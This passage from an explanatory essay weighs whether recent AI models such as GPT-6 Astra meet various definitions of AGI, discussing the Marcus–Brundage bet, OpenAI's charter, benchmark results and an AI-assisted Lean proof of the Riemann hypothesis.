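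To pass, a system that does all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the four that very few people can do. Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if passing is a requirement for AGI, since nearly every human would fail. But Marcus and Brundage say only that passing would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open whether a system that fails could also be an AGI.

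However, the test lets a system skip easy tasks. A system that couldn't follow a film or a novel could still pass by doing the other eight. But it would have to parse sentences, even though none of the task descriptions mentions parsing, because only the video games and perhaps some scientific discoveries could be done without language.

A panel of judges will officially decide how many of the bet's tasks AI has done. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, the count was zero. Two tasks now look close. Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3, but those are small puzzles on a grid, and the bet covers almost any video game. AGI Society reports that Astra also translated a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations into checkable form. One proof, however difficult, isn't enough, because the suggested standard for the bet is 20 successes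 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The stakes show how confident Brundage was. He pays $20,000 if he loses and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, both to charity. Considered purely as a gamble, Brundage's side breaks even only if his chance of winning is

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.91.$$

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". News reports of Astra's launch gave different definitions. Fortune wrote that OpenAI once required "all" economically valuable work, and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI means systems generally smarter than humans. A system that outperformed people at 60% of paid work would meet the charter's definition but not the one Fortune reported.

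Early in 2026, Todd took the charter to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and judged that AI had clearly not reached that point. Astra is better than the models he had in mind. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two other tests of AI agents.

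These scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people, because that requires comparing it with people doing the same work. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. But OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026.

The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only for 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. Most employers want more than 80%. The essay describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without much thought, and lost $62,000 in four months. Most of that happened before Astra came out, so it is better evidence about AI in the first half of 2026 than about Astra.

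The evidence suggests that Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition, but it is hard to say how far short it falls without a proper comparison with people.

Even with perfect data, the definition has a peculiar feature, because the value of work depends on who can do it. Suppose people do $100 billion of work a year, and AI learns to do $60 billion of it better than they can. AI now outperforms people at most of the work. If competition then cuts the price of that part by 90%, it is worth only $6 billion, and AI's share of the total is

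$$\frac{6}{6 + 40} \approx 13\%.$$

The AI is as capable as before, but it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could avoid this only by measuring value at the prices of a fixed year.

Under the charter's definition, parsing counts only as far as jobs require it. Anyone who works from emails needs it, but hardly anyone is paid to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical, so a system could always get that wrong and still meet the definition.

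The definition of AGI once had legal consequences for OpenAI. According to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a leaked agreement set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI condition.

### What a proof can tell us about everything else

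The most impressive results of the autumn were in mathematics. In ten days of November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A 16-year-old also used AI on her laptop to settle several conjectures in combinatorics.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

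$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers $s$. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis puts every zero of this function on a single line, where the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had long known that every such zero is less than 1/2 away from the line.

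Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner on 19 November at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was several years off. He advised against being sure, because AI had already shown that the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's models to prove that this distance is zero, as the hypothesis states. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community has verified it.

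Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. One of his reasons is that Alpöge guided Claude for months, which an AGI would not have needed. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude replaced mathematicians, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it is an AGI, because a typical adult couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of guidance.

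Marcus's other reason is better. Claude could check its work with Lean and draw on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and fields like medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't lead to much else. The comparison is partly unfair to Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude can also read a contract. But Marcus may be right that the method behind the proof won't work as well on contracts.

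Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), draws the more alarming conclusion that the methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. He also answers the suspicion that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to suit it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

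Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect the methods to work best where someone can check the answer, but they disagree about how much that covers. Basic parsing is easy to check because a question like who killed whom in "The man was killed by the lion" has a definite answer, so a developer can test a model on millions of such sentences. It is much harder to check whether a model knows when to laugh at a film.

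Skill in one field doesn't establish skill in another. Lee found that the ranking changed even between mathematics and programming, which are closely related. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences between two very capable models are small, so success in one field is some evidence about a neighbouring field, but much weaker evidence about a distant one.

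### Adding up different models

People often list such achievements as things "AI" can do. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As AGI Society points out, the Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra. Astra only formalised and checked it. Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3. No single system has done all three, so the list is not evidence that Astra or any other model is an AGI.

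Suppose three systems each score 100 in a different field and 40 in the other two. The best scores in each field average 100, although each system averages only 60. Treating the 100 as one system's average is the same mistake as crediting one person with everything that any human has done.

A combination of models can count if somebody builds it, because a program that sends each request to the most suitable model is a system in its own right. Musser notes that today's language models already use other software where they are weak. But such a program has to recognise which model a task needs and handle the many tasks that need several at once. For example, a scientist who reads a badly written message from a colleague, works out what it means and proves the theorem it asks about needs all of those skills together. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, since people also prepare for new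 jobs, but not ten completely separate systems.

### Arriving somewhere vague

Since September, newer models have closed some of Astra's gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, does much better on easy visual tasks and has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Those results strengthen the case for calling it an AGI, but they don't show how it compares with people at most paid work or how many of the ten tasks it can do. VentureBeat wrote on 27 November that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

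Huxiu's essay argues that if AI had really crossed the threshold, people would have stopped arguing about it, so Astra can't be an AGI. A comparison by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests otherwise. He likens progress toward AGI to driving toward the San Francisco Bay Area. From far away, everyone in the car agrees on which way to go. Closer in, they can start to disagree about whether they have arrived, because the region has no sharp edge. One passenger may count the first distant suburb, while another waits for the Golden Gate Bridge. Their disagreement doesn't show that the car is still far away, since they would be unlikely to have it until they were close.
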